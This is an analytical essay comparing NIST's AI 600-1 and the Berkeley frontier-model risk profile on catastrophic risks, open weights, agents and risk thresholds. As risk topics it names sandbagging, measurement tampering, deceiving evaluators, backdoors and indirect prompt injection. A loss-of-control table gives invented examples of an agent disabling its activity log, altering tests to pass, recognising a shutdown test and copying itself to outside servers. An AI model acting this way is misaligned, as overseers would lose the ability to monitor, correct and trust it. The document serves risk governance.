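Parts of version 1.1 are also out of date. It was finished before the EU had drafted its Code of Practice and before President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110. Govern 1.1 therefore directs developers to the order's reporting requirements, although a footnote says the order no longer applies. The examples of frontier models date from August 2024. The profile advises readers to replace any obsolete guidance with a current equivalent.

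The profiles also cover a limited range of subjects. A hospital or bank that builds a product on a general-purpose model will need further guidance for its own sector. Developers also need other guidance for tasks such as securing their network equipment.

Open weights were among the hardest issues. The authors see great value in open-source software and outside access to models, partly because more people can then look for safety problems. However, anyone can misuse published weights, and the developer cannot recall them. The authors argue that companies can provide many of the same benefits by publishing more information or releasing the weights of smaller, less capable models.

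For frontier models, the general-purpose AI profile's compromise under Manage 2.4 is a staged release. The developer first offers the model through a closed service or controlled access. It publishes the weights only if no substantial harm has emerged over a "sufficient time period" and it is confident enough that it can manage the risks, including misuse. According to the profile, this confidence is likely to be particularly difficult to establish for the largest and most capable models, which should be evaluated longest and most thoroughly before release.

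This position is reasonable, but much depends on what counts as "sufficient". A company eager to publish could decide that a few weeks without incident were enough. A staged release also gives a company time to test a model but doesn't ensure that it does. The profile gives the example of xAI, which released Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, but it has no information on what safety tests xAI had carried out.

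The profiles also suggest that a developer planning to publish weights can compare its model with other open models when deciding whether it is at the frontier. That could bring more models under the stricter guidance, because a leading open model would count as a frontier model even if the best closed models were well ahead of it.

### Topics left for later versions

The authors kept a list of important topics on which they could not yet give actionable guidance. It includes:

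- methods for interpreting what happens inside large models;
- ways to measure how general a model's abilities are;
- ways to measure whether a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals;
- the potential for a model to improve itself, for example by rewriting its own training code;
- situational awareness, meaning a model's knowledge of itself and the people interacting with it;
- measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates measurements to create the illusion of good results;
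- AI agents.

Some of these gaps affect the minimum expectations. Red-teaming under Measure 1.1 is less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested or can manipulate the results. Version 1.1 expanded the warnings about sandbagging, where a model conceals its abilities during an evaluation. But it recommends no method for detecting measurement tampering, because the best one identified was not robust. A developer can still record the risk under Measure 3.2, which at least keeps it from treating a clean test result as conclusive.

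The authors expected to produce annual updates. *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, from CITRIS, the University of California institute where one of them directed a policy lab, announced version 1.1 as the first update. On that schedule, version 1.2 was due around January 2026, but it is unclear whether it has appeared.

### The profile for AI agents

In January 2025 the authors thought they knew too little about agents to offer much practical guidance. They said the technology was in its early stages and quoted Anthropic's warning that its computer-using model was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". But they were already worried, because researchers had shown that people could build malicious agents from open models and that some leading models would carry out harmful multi-step tasks even when no one tried to bypass their safeguards.

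The centre published a separate Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile in February 2026. It is 67 pages long, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026), and five of its six authors had worked on version 1.1. The profile argues that model-centred approaches cannot adequately address agents, which can make decisions independently and pursue their own sub-goals.

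This partly reverses a choice made a year earlier. Version 1.1 changed most references to general-purpose "systems" to "models" because a single large model usually formed the core of a product and its developer was best placed to manage many of the risks. That works fairly well for a chatbot, where most of the danger comes from what the model might write.

An agent's risks also depend on which tools and accounts it can use, and on how long it works before a person checks the results. Suppose two firms build agents on the same model, one that can only search a product catalogue and one that can send payments. Testing only the underlying model would miss much of the difference in risk. Version 1.1 includes advice to consider the tools that downstream products might foreseeably give a model, but the model's developer would be guessing at other firms' decisions.

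PPC Land reported that the new profile introduces specialised governance controls for increasingly autonomous agents. Such controls would have fit under Govern 3.2, the subcategory on human oversight, in the earlier profile. The earlier profile's only original guidance there is a pointer to Govern 2.1, alongside excerpts from AI 600-1 on matters such as acceptable use, user feedback and threat modelling. A company deploying an agent also has to decide which actions need a person's approval and who may interrupt the agent during a task.

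PPC Land called the agentic profile a significant departure from frameworks designed for "static AI models". The launch notice, Bay Area Science's *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, said more modestly that agents share many of the risks of other advanced AI systems but pose new challenges because they can operate independently. If that is right, a frontier developer that builds agents still needs the general-purpose profile for the underlying model.

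## Identifying catastrophic risks

A catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm to a whole society, such as an engineered epidemic or the failure of several power grids at once. Developers look for these risks mainly under the Map function. NIST's profile, AI 600-1, has them start from twelve risks for which there was already evidence in 2024, while the Berkeley profile has them start from how bad a model's consequences could be, even if nobody can say how likely those consequences are.

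NIST's early plans for the AI RMF were closer to Berkeley's approach. Its 2021 concept paper proposed managing the combined risk from unlikely but very harmful effects of AI, and ensuring "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Barrett and colleagues quoted this passage in their 2022 proposal and observed that NIST had since treated catastrophic risks more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST’s Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022) made a similar case about NIST's March 2022 draft.

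Version 1.0 of the AI RMF counts a system as unacceptably risky when, among other things, "catastrophic risks are present". In the matching passage of AI 600-1 (GV-1.3-006), NIST instead wrote "large-scale risks could occur". The new wording is broader in one way, because the risk only has to be possible. But "large-scale" is vague, and NIST doesn't define it by a number of deaths or a dollar amount, whereas some US state laws now define catastrophic risk that way.

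### Weapons and hacking in AI 600-1

The entry on CBRN weapons is the obvious place to start in AI 600-1. NIST acknowledges that much of the relevant chemical and biological knowledge is already public, but is concerned that a language model could find and explain it for someone with no scientific training.

NIST then cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and infrastructure to produce a weapon. How much a model helps therefore depends on what is stopping the attacker. A group that has a laboratory but lacks knowledge might gain a lot from a capable chatbot, while a group with neither might gain little.

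The research covered models available before July 2024, so a developer can't rely on it for reassurance about a model built in 2026. NIST recommended continuing to monitor how much AI tools help with weapons planning and which data and tools a system can access. This access matters because NIST thought biological design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data, might help people design harmful agents in ways that text-based models could not. A frontier developer should therefore test its model together with any of these tools that the model can operate.

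The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) objected that NIST's draft limited this risk to "CBRN information". Citing an interim international report on AI safety, it argued that current models could also give people more access to hands-on expertise and extend the limits of what was possible. The final entry has a wider title, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", and its definition includes design capabilities. But NIST still describes practical expertise as something an attacker would need to have, and does not mention that a model might supply part of it.

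This disagreement affects which tests a developer runs. A written virology exam can show whether a model has the information, but testing whether it supplies expertise requires something closer to laboratory work, such as checking whether the model can spot a beginner's mistake in a harmless procedure and explain how to correct it.

Under GV-1.3-003, a developer writes a test plan and a response policy before it develops a highly capable model. The plan covers CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities. Other actions include checking the training data for weapons information (MS-2.6-002) and testing how the system handles requests that could lead to weapons creation (MS-2.6-006). A developer that did all this would have reasonable documentation on CBRN misuse before release.

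The entry on information security is supported by stronger evidence. NIST cited reports that language models could already discover some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. It also warned that sophisticated attackers might build AI assistants to advise them on how to avoid detection and gain further privileges after a break-in.

Attackers also target AI systems themselves. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. Security researchers have shown that attackers could use this to steal private data or run malicious code on someone else's machine. Attackers might also corrupt the training data or steal the model's weights.

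MS-2.7-007 covers much of this through red-teaming, including tests of whether people can use the model to attack other systems, but it doesn't distinguish a hacked email account from an attack on a national power grid. A developer looking for catastrophic risks has to assess the scale of harm separately, for example by checking which of the vulnerabilities its model can find are in software that hospitals or electricity companies use.

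### Severe harm in the Berkeley profile

Under Map 1.1, the Berkeley profile starts with reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, including those the developer never intended. Examples range from toxic content and disinformation to help with cyber and CBRN weapons. A misuse can be foreseeable before anyone has tried it, so this test covers more risks than NIST's requirement for existing evidence.

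The developer then identifies who could be harmed. For individuals, the paper turns articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions, such as whether the system's decisions could affect someone's right to life or whether a government could use it for unlawful surveillance. For society, the possible impacts include damage to critical infrastructure, national security and democratic institutions.

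Under Map 5.1, the developer checks for factors that could make the harm significant, severe or catastrophic:

- bias and discrimination that are correlated across many uses;
- damage to trust in society or to democratic processes;
- correlated robustness failures, in which many systems fail in the same way;
- high-impact misuse, such as for cyber or CBRN weapons;
- an ability to manipulate or deceive people in harmful ways;
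- loss of understanding and control of an AI system in the real world.

Bias belongs alongside weapons here because, according to the 2022 proposal, harms to individuals or groups can become large-scale risks when they accumulate or are correlated. One lender that wrongly rejects applicants from a particular group does limited damage, but if most lenders use the same model, those applicants may have nowhere else to borrow.

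The profile recommends that developers consider the magnitude of an impact as well as its likelihood, especially when the effects would be catastrophic and irreversible. A company that ranked its risks by likelihood alone would place rude chatbot replies far above an engineered epidemic.

A developer can rate magnitude using the scale in the 2022 proposal by Barrett and colleagues. They adapted it from SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessment. They extended the category for harm to the nation to cover "society as a whole" and added factors that could lead to catastrophe. Security staff who already use SP 800-30 would find most of the scale familiar.

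### Correlated failures, manipulation and poor test results

Three of the dangers covered in the Berkeley profile are hard to find in AI 600-1, although NIST touches on parts of each.

Correlated failures are the easiest risks for a single company to miss. Suppose a hospital group, a bank and an electricity company all use the same model, and an unusual kind of input makes it fail. Each may have judged that it could cope with an outage, without considering that the others would fail on the same day. The model's developer is better placed to notice the problem because it at least knows who its direct customers are.

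NIST calls this "algorithmic monoculture" and warns that foundation models can become single points of failure. It suggests that developers consider a special risk level for monoculture (GV-1.3-005). But NIST tags this action only under harmful bias and homogenisation, so an engineer searching under information security would not find it.

NIST's discussion of manipulation concentrates on how people use generated content, such as by aiming disinformation at particular demographic groups. Its entry on confabulation, where the false statements are errors, also notes that researchers were only beginning to study how far language models can deceive people. NIST removed deceptive behaviour from its draft definition of human-AI configuration, so the final list of risks has no obvious place for a model that misleads people to achieve a goal. Under the Berkeley profile, a developer would record this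 ability at Map 5.1 whether or not a person had directed the deception.

Sandbagging differs from the other dangers because a model that hides its abilities makes all of them harder to detect. NIST sensibly advises developers to avoid drawing conclusions about a model from narrow or anecdotal assessments (MS-2.5-001) and to check that each metric measures what they intended (MS-2.13-001). This advice helps when a test is badly designed, but NIST does not address a model that performs below its ability.

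The Berkeley warnings about sandbagging and situational awareness come under Map 5.1. Barrett and colleagues also warn there that backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, may be impossible to remove. A developer that takes these warnings seriously would report a low score on a biological weapons test by saying that the model did not help under the test conditions, without claiming that it cannot help.

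### Loss of control as a worked example

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a developer is training an agent to write software and plans to let it work on the company's own servers for many hours at a time. The table gives invented examples of entries that the developer might write for this agent under real provisions of each document.

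| Document | Provision | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| AI 600-1 | GV-3.2-005: threat modelling | An attacker could take over the agent through a web page that it reads. |
| AI 600-1 | MP-5.1-005: tests for unforeseen failures | The agent switched off its activity log to finish a task sooner. |
| AI 600-1 | MS-2.7-001: security threats | We rate the likelihood of unauthorised actions as medium and the magnitude as high. |
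| AI 600-1 | MS-1.1-009: risks that cannot be measured | We can't say how often the agent would do this outside the test, because we have too few realistic trials. |
| AI 600-1 | GV-1.7-001: deactivation | The operations team can cut off the agent's access to all servers. |
| Berkeley profile | Map 1.3: objectives | We reward the agent when its code passes tests, so it may learn to alter the tests. |
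| Berkeley profile | Map 5.1: severe and catastrophic harm | If the agent copied itself to outside servers, we might be unable to recall it. |
| Berkeley profile | Measure 1.1: red-teaming | The agent did not resist shutdown, but it may have recognised the test. |
| Berkeley profile | Measure 3.2: risks that are hard to assess | We have no reliable measure of whether the agent's goals match ours, and will review this after each major training run. |

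The AI 600-1 entries are useful, and a careful team might reach most of the same conclusions from them. Their main weakness is that they don't prompt the developer to consider loss of control during planning, because it is not among the twelve risks. In this example, the subject comes up only because testers happened to see the agent switch off its log.

NIST comes closest to naming the danger in MS-2.7-001, which lists "autonomous agents" as a threat between reverse engineering and model theft. Because most of the list concerns attackers, a security team could easily take the phrase to mean an intruder's agents and never consider the threat from its own agents.

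The tags make the relevant actions harder to find. MS-1.1-009 applies to every generative AI risk that a company cannot measure quantitatively, yet its only tag is information integrity. MS-3.2-001, which advises developers to set up ways to identify emergent risks and to consult outsiders, is tagged with human-AI configuration and confabulation. A frontier developer that filtered the 212 actions for CBRN and information security would miss both.

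A developer using the Berkeley profile raises the issue earlier, when it sets the model's objective. Under Map 1.3, Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers consider what perverse behaviour an objective could encourage. Their example is a social media algorithm that is rewarded for increasing engagement and learns to do so by showing people extremist content or disinformation.

The authors also give an example of a policy that a developer could set under Map 1.5. The company would not develop or deploy agents that are capable enough to cause physical or psychological harm and have a "substantial chance of not correctly following human intentions". The policy applies where nobody can yet adequately prevent or detect the problem. To apply the policy, the developer needs evidence of what the agent can do and how reliably it follows instructions.

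Evidence on reliability is difficult to get, because a company can hardly estimate the chance of a fault it has no adequate way to detect. Teams might disagree about whether the policy rules out every capable agent or none. Still, the Berkeley record is better for this risk because it documents the concern before training begins, while the company can still easily change the objective or limit the agent's access.

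### Whether to include speculative risks

NIST states that AI 600-1 does not consider "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". It explains that some risks are unknown and therefore hard to evaluate, and that the science of measuring AI and its safety is generally immature. It says it may add risks in later updates.

NIST defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. For a failure that would kill a million people, the expected loss is 10,000 lives if the probability is one in 100, but ten if it is one in 100,000. When nobody can tell which probability is closer to the truth, a company cannot use this calculation to decide whether the failure belongs at the top of its list of risks or near the bottom.

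A safety team also has limited time, so a month spent on an imagined AI takeover leaves a month less for preventing abusive images of children, which people are already making with these systems. And it is much easier for an auditor to check whether a company tested its filters for such images than whether it thought hard enough about a hypothetical disaster. In 2022, Barrett and colleagues accepted part of this concern by making it a criterion that their guidance not impose unreasonable costs.

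The counterargument is that if developers wait for evidence that a model can cause a catastrophe, the evidence may come from the catastrophe itself. Waiting matters less for ordinary product faults, because a company can fix the fault and compensate the customer, but it can't undo the release of a dangerous model's weights or an epidemic that has begun.

NIST's cut-off also affects frontier developers more than other users of the profile. A hospital choosing a chatbot in 2024 had little reason to plan for more advanced future systems, but those systems were a frontier developer's next product. NIST has not updated its list of risks since publishing it in July 2024, although companies have released several generations of models since then.

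NIST did not apply its own rule strictly either, or it would have cut much of its CBRN entry. The entry opens with "In the future", cites studies that found little added danger, and describes some capabilities that NIST concedes were beyond existing tools. NIST presumably kept this material because the possible harm is so great, and it was right to do so, but the same reasoning would support an entry on loss of control. The two risks differed in degree, since researchers had at least tested models for help with biological attacks, and the weapons themselves already existed.

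The objection about scarce attention is stronger against expensive tests than against keeping a written record. Writing a paragraph in a risk register takes about an hour, and someone can return to it when a new model or a strange test result makes the danger more plausible. Barrett and colleagues recommend roughly this approach under Measure 3.2, as does NIST in MS-1.1-009. People may file worries in the register and forget them, so each entry needs a named owner and a review date.

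Loss of control has also become much harder to call speculative. The federal incident practices of late 2026, which followed incidents involving AI agents, cover this kind of behaviour. The EU's Code of Practice had already named loss of control as one of its four specified systemic risks. A frontier developer that still works from the twelve risks in AI 600-1 should therefore add loss of control to its list.

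## Setting risk tolerance and thresholds

A developer that has listed its risks must decide how much of each it will accept. Under the AI RMF, organisations document this risk tolerance (Map 1.5) and match their risk management to it (Govern 1.3). NIST does not prescribe a tolerance, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) noted that NIST also gave little guidance on how to define or use one.

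NIST comes closest to setting a limit in a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote under Map 1.5. It advises organisations to stop development and deployment safely when, among other things, "catastrophic risks are present", and to wait until they can manage the risks. If a one-in-a-billion chance counts as "present", almost any model with some knowledge of biology poses a catastrophic risk, so the developer still has to specify what probability is too high.

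The NIST framework does not prescribe a risk tolerance, which suits most of its users. A hospital or bank, for example, can often use a limit set by its regulator. For frontier AI, however, regulators were only starting to discuss such limits in 2024.

### The seven actions under Govern 1.3

In AI 600-1, NIST suggests seven actions for Govern 1.3. The first, GV-1.3-001, lists nine factors to consider when defining risk tiers, the levels that determine how much scrutiny a system gets. The factors include harm to public safety or fundamental rights, possible malicious use, new security vulnerabilities, psychological effects on users and unequal effects on different groups.

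NIST doesn't say how many tiers to have, how to weigh the factors or what to do with a system in the top tier. The factors would help a hospital distinguish a scheduling assistant from a diagnostic tool. They are less useful to a frontier developer, because nearly all nine apply to a general-purpose model, and each new model would probably fall in the top tier, as the previous one did.

Under GV-1.3-002, an organisation sets minimum thresholds for "performance or assurance criteria" and reviews them when deciding whether to approve a deployment. A minimum suits qualities that a developer wants more of, such as accuracy, but for help with weapons it needs a maximum. To fit the wording, the developer can instead set a minimum for its safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests they must block. It then also has to decide what share is enough.

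Murray and colleagues wanted developers to specify which levels of risk were acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable only in certain circumstances. NIST's final action mentions both capabilities and risks but leaves developers to work out how the two relate.

The test plan in GV-1.3-003 calls for periodic evaluation but sets no interval, so a developer could use the Berkeley schedule. GV-1.3-004 advises organisations to ask the communities concerned which uses are unacceptable, and GV-1.3-005 advises keeping an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, including those that are expected but not yet seen.

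GV-1.3-006 is about revising the risk tolerance itself. Besides severe harms, NIST's reasons for doing so include effects on democratic processes, unknown long-term performance and an immature safety culture. An immature safety culture is a good reason for a company to be stricter with itself, but it also makes the company unlikely to recognize the problem. GV-1.3-007 is a plan to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable.

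### Berkeley's guidance on Map 1.5

NIST wrote no actions for Map 1.5 in AI 600-1, so the Berkeley profile by Barrett and colleagues is the main source of advice on setting risk tolerance. It recommends a policy on unacceptable-risk thresholds that at least rules out a "substantial probability" of significant, severe or catastrophic outcomes that the developer has not adequately mitigated. The thresholds can be numbers, descriptions or a combination.

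Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to consider more than their own tolerance. In business, risk tolerance usually refers to a company's own losses, such as those from lawsuits or a damaged reputation, but an engineered epidemic would mostly harm people outside the company. They therefore want the thresholds to reflect widely recognised ideas of what is unacceptable to users, affected communities and society. One of their sources is the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, under which organisations should not build or deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights.

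Because frontier models may have undiscovered abilities, one proposal is to leave a margin of safety between the worst plausible failure and the threshold. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected load.

Under the guidance excerpted from NIST's Playbook, an organisation defines levels of risk from negligible to critical. It sets a maximum above which it will not deploy a system or will retire it early, and records the criteria and assumptions behind that maximum. Under Govern 5.2, it assigns each system a risk level based on the size and likelihood of a possible impact, perhaps using a red, amber and green scale. It also has policies for approving a system, approving it with conditions or rejecting it.

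A developer could follow all this and still disagree with its own auditors about whether a given chance was "substantial". The centre's next paper partly defined the word.

### CLTC's thresholds for intolerable risk

In May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes how to define such thresholds. Its five authors had all worked on version 1.1 of the Berkeley profile.

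They reviewed lists of AI risks, companies' frameworks and risk assessment in industries such as aviation and nuclear energy. They then took comments at a roundtable in November 2024 and an online workshop in December. Their first draft covered only malicious uses of a model's capabilities. After the consultations they added harms that accumulate over many uses, such as discrimination and the loss of jobs. The final paper has thresholds in eight areas, shortened here:

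| Risk area | A model crosses the threshold if, for example, it... |
|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific literature and manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
| Cyberattacks | can help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or opens up targets that attackers could not previously reach |
| Model autonomy | can copy itself or escape, or substantially speeds up AI research |
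| Persuasion and manipulation | outdoes existing methods of fraud, or spreads misinformation that causes immediate severe harm |
| Deception | can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its capabilities or safety |
| Toxicity | produces illegal content on request, or has a strong link to large-scale violence |
| Discrimination | exceeds industry limits on bias and produces substantially unequal outcomes |
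| Socioeconomic disruption | can displace so many workers, without measures such as a basic income, that large groups have no means to live |

Raman and colleagues wanted others to add explicit tolerances and likelihoods to these descriptions. They also accepted that crossing some thresholds should lead to closer risk management rather than an immediate halt.

Some of the thresholds are more useful to a developer than others. A developer can test whether a model helps people plan a chemical attack, but can hardly test before release whether displaced workers will end up destitute, since much of that depends on what governments do. The paper calls intolerable risks "absolute", meaning that no benefit could justify them. This is easy to accept for an engineered epidemic but harder for automation, where any sensible judgment has to consider the benefits.

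The most exact proposals concern CBRN weapons and use human uplift studies. In such a study, some participants plan an attack with only the internet, and others have the internet and the model. Experts rate the plans for accuracy, completeness and chance of success, and the difference between the groups is the uplift. Raman and colleagues would treat a model as intolerable if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it did one of the following:

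- raised the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raised the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of the plan by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
- took a novice halfway to the level of a human expert, provided that this was a gain of at least 10 points.

If novices scored 20 and experts 60, for example, the third rule would apply at 40. The halfway point is meant to leave a margin before expert level, especially for models with published weights. "Substantial" means more than merely detectable, so that a developer isn't punished for running a study sensitive enough to find a small effect. A small effect should still lead to more testing.

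How a developer handles uncertainty can determine whether a result is judged to cross a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a gain of 25 points, and a study finds an average gain of 15, with a confidence interval from 2 to 28. The average is below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it. Raman and colleagues mention both comparisons and advise running a larger study when the interval includes the threshold. They also argue that developers should disregard a model's safeguards when applying some thresholds, because people can often bypass the safeguards or train them away.

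Their threshold for deception is more tentative. Nobody has a dependable test for whether a model deceives its evaluators, so they use situational awareness as an early sign. A model would meet the threshold if it could tell an evaluation from real use at least 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, unless there was strong evidence that its goals matched its developer's.

On a test of only 100 questions, a model that guesses would score 60 or more about 3% of the time, so a developer needs a much larger test. Even then, a model able to recognise evaluations could answer at random, a problem the paper itself raises. A score above 60% is therefore a useful warning, but a score of 50% is weak evidence of safety.

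### Deriving a capability threshold from a risk threshold

Most of CLTC's proposals are capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable likelihood of a harm of a given size. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage.

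Capabilities are much easier to test than risk, but they are only a rough guide to it. The harm a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society can defend itself. Two models with the same score on a biology test could pose very different risks if one developer checked its users' identities and the other published its model's weights.

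Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. The company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would pass the threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold. The risk model also helps the company identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back down, which must be in place before it releases an AI model that crosses the capability threshold.

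The risk threshold needs a clear scope, or two teams will calculate different things:

- **Which harms:** The US space industry once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three. A company that kept the combined limit but counted only one danger would be about three times too lenient.
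- **Over what period:** A year fits the way companies plan, but developing a biological weapon may take longer.
- **Compared with what:** Where a danger already exists, the threshold usually concerns the increase that the model causes. The company should state it in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.
- **Through what chain of causes:** The company might include attacks by people using its model but exclude the indirect effects of lost jobs.

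AI developers could borrow risk thresholds from other industries, though these vary enormously. US aviation rules allow a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

Many regulators set two limits on risk. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable. Between the two, an operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Two limits could suit frontier developers better than one, since they give developers a reason to keep improving safeguards after meeting the minimum.

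### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A company decides that a new model may add no more than one successful biological attack every 1,000 years, counting only attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. It then makes four estimates:

- 50 groups in the world have the motive and could get the model and basic materials.
- Each group has a 2% chance of attempting an attack in a given year.
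- An attempt has a 0.1% chance of success without the model.
- An attempt has a 0.3% chance of success with it.

The increase in risk is the number of groups, times the chance of an attempt, times the difference between the two chances of success:

50 × 0.02 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.002 additional attacks a year

That is one additional attack every 500 years, or twice the tolerance. The company should not release the model without further safeguards.

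The company can also work backwards from its risk tolerance to a capability threshold. The estimates imply one attempt a year, so the tolerance allows the chance of success to rise by 0.1 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.2%. The company asks specialists what a model would have to do to produce that rise. They might say it would have to correct most of the mistakes novices make in a harmless laboratory exercise. The company can test for that ability, and it requires stronger safeguards for any model that has it.

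The chance of an attempt is probably the hardest of the four numbers to know. The table changes only that one:

| Chance that a group attempts an attack in a year | Additional attacks | Compared with the tolerance | Highest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | One every 5,000 years | One-fifth of it | 1.1% |
| 2% | One every 500 years | Twice | 0.2% |
| 10% | One every 100 years | Ten times | 0.12% |

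Reasonable people could hold any of these views about terrorists' intentions, but the model passes comfortably under one and fails badly under another. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to try. If the model doubled the attempts in the middle row, it would add one attack every 200 years.

The uncertainty matters less under a stricter tolerance. If the company had adopted the most lenient accepted level for 1,000 deaths, which is one in a million a year, the model would fail in every row, with a risk at least 200 times the limit. The company could then make its decision without settling the argument about terrorists.

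The example also shows a weakness in testing each stage of an attack separately, as CLTC's 25-point rule does. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of a biological attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Suppose a group has a 25% chance of completing each stage, and success at one stage doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing all five is about 0.1%.

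A model that raised the chance at one stage from 25% to 50% would trigger the rule and raise the overall chance to about 0.2%. A model that raised the chance at every stage from 25% to 31% would increase the overall chance more, to almost 0.3%, without triggering the rule. A developer that uses the 25-point rule should therefore also add up the smaller gains. Raman and colleagues advise evaluators to consider how capabilities combine, but their numerical rule doesn't account for this.

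### Whether a company should choose the public's risk

The company in the example chose a tolerance of one attack every 1,000 years on behalf of everyone who might die in one. It would earn the revenue from the model, while people who had never used it would share the danger. Raman and colleagues argue that industry should not set such limits alone. They note that attitudes to risk differ between countries, and that infrastructure damage a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. They also cite a survey by Uuk and colleagues (2024), in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set these thresholds.

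Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set limits on AI risk, but they argue that companies already make this choice implicitly whenever they develop or release a model. Writing the limit down in advance makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the risk was acceptable. Stating limits for different dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths, also lets the company notice if it is much stricter about one than another.

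The objection is right about who should decide, but it is a poor reason for a developer to wait for a regulator before setting the risk tolerance that Map 1.5 calls for. It instead supports publishing the tolerance and explaining how the developer chose the number, so that people outside the company can dispute it. NIST's advice to consult communities about unacceptable uses helps a little, but a list of forbidden uses does not specify how much risk is acceptable.

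Regulators would not find it easy to set a threshold either. One of the three usual methods that Koessler and colleagues describe is to look at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, but drivers benefit from the journey and can choose not to make it. Another is to copy a limit from a different industry, but these limits vary widely and it is unclear which to use.

The third method is to weigh costs and benefits. Maritime regulators have done this by using company revenue as a measure of social benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may leave out much of the value of a scientific advance. Whoever sets the tolerance must also decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and whether it is worse to block a safe model or to release a dangerous one.

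### Whether anyone can estimate the probabilities

There are few past incidents from which to calculate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so estimates come mostly from risk models and expert judgment. Koessler and colleagues regard this as the main argument against risk thresholds. The relevant information is also split between organizations. In the worked example, a company could estimate how much its AI model would help attackers, but intelligence agencies would know more about how many groups might attempt an attack.

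Experts struggle to agree even in an older field. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that accidental releases from laboratories could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. The ends of that range differ by a factor of more than 20, and critics heavily disputed the assumptions behind the estimate.

Another danger is that a company will choose assumptions because they produce a low number. In the example, an executive who wanted to release the model would only have to argue for the top row of the table, and the calculation would make a commercial decision look scientific.

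Koessler and colleagues suggest several ways to limit this. A company can bring in outside assessors and ask different people to estimate different stages of an attack, so that no single person controls the final estimate. Regulators can check the work or make their own estimates. Companies and regulators can also collect data on near misses and smaller harms, which are more common than catastrophes and may show which assumptions are wrong.

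They also recommend that, for now, risk estimates should inform decisions without determining them. Crossing a risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or run more tests, while capability thresholds would mainly determine whether a release can go ahead. A company may even keep a capability threshold that its risk estimate suggests is too lenient, if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. That exception is sensible in principle, but a company in a hurry would use it too, so any company relying on it should have to record its reasons.

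Raman and colleagues are more willing to set thresholds without probabilities. They acknowledge that a novice's access to weapons knowledge might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of getting the materials. Because nobody can reliably estimate that chance, they set the threshold low anyway and aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect". Koessler and colleagues warn that ignoring likelihood can make capability thresholds too strict.

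The choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse. The cautious approach is more convincing for irreversible harms such as an epidemic, while the drawbacks of being too strict deserve more weight for many software vulnerabilities, which people can repair. Raman and colleagues partly accept this distinction and suggest the limit may need to come earlier for CBRN weapons than for hacking because physical defences take longer to build.

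In 2025, Wisakanto and colleagues sought better risk estimates by adapting probabilistic risk assessment, a method common in other high-risk industries, into a workbook for AI. Assessors consider a model's capabilities, its areas of knowledge and the parts of society it could affect. They estimate how likely and how severe the resulting harms would be, including harms that escalate or set off others. The workbook produces a report card of risk levels.

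Raman and colleagues found the method highly useful for comparing different kinds of risk, but warned that a company using it alone might attend only to risks whose probability can be meaningfully estimated. They were not ready to recommend any single method on its own. Loss of control is the obvious risk that such a company could miss. A developer can still set a capability threshold for it, such as a model's ability to copy itself to outside servers, and stop well short of that threshold while the probability remains unknown.

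## Responsibility across the value chain, executives and boards

A risk threshold has no effect unless someone is assigned to test against it and someone with authority acts on the result. Under Govern 2.1, Barrett and colleagues make a company responsible for a risk task if it has the information, access or ability for "constructive action", or the opportunity to develop that ability. A company is also responsible if it is much better placed to do the task than others in the value chain, the series of companies a model passes through on its way to users.

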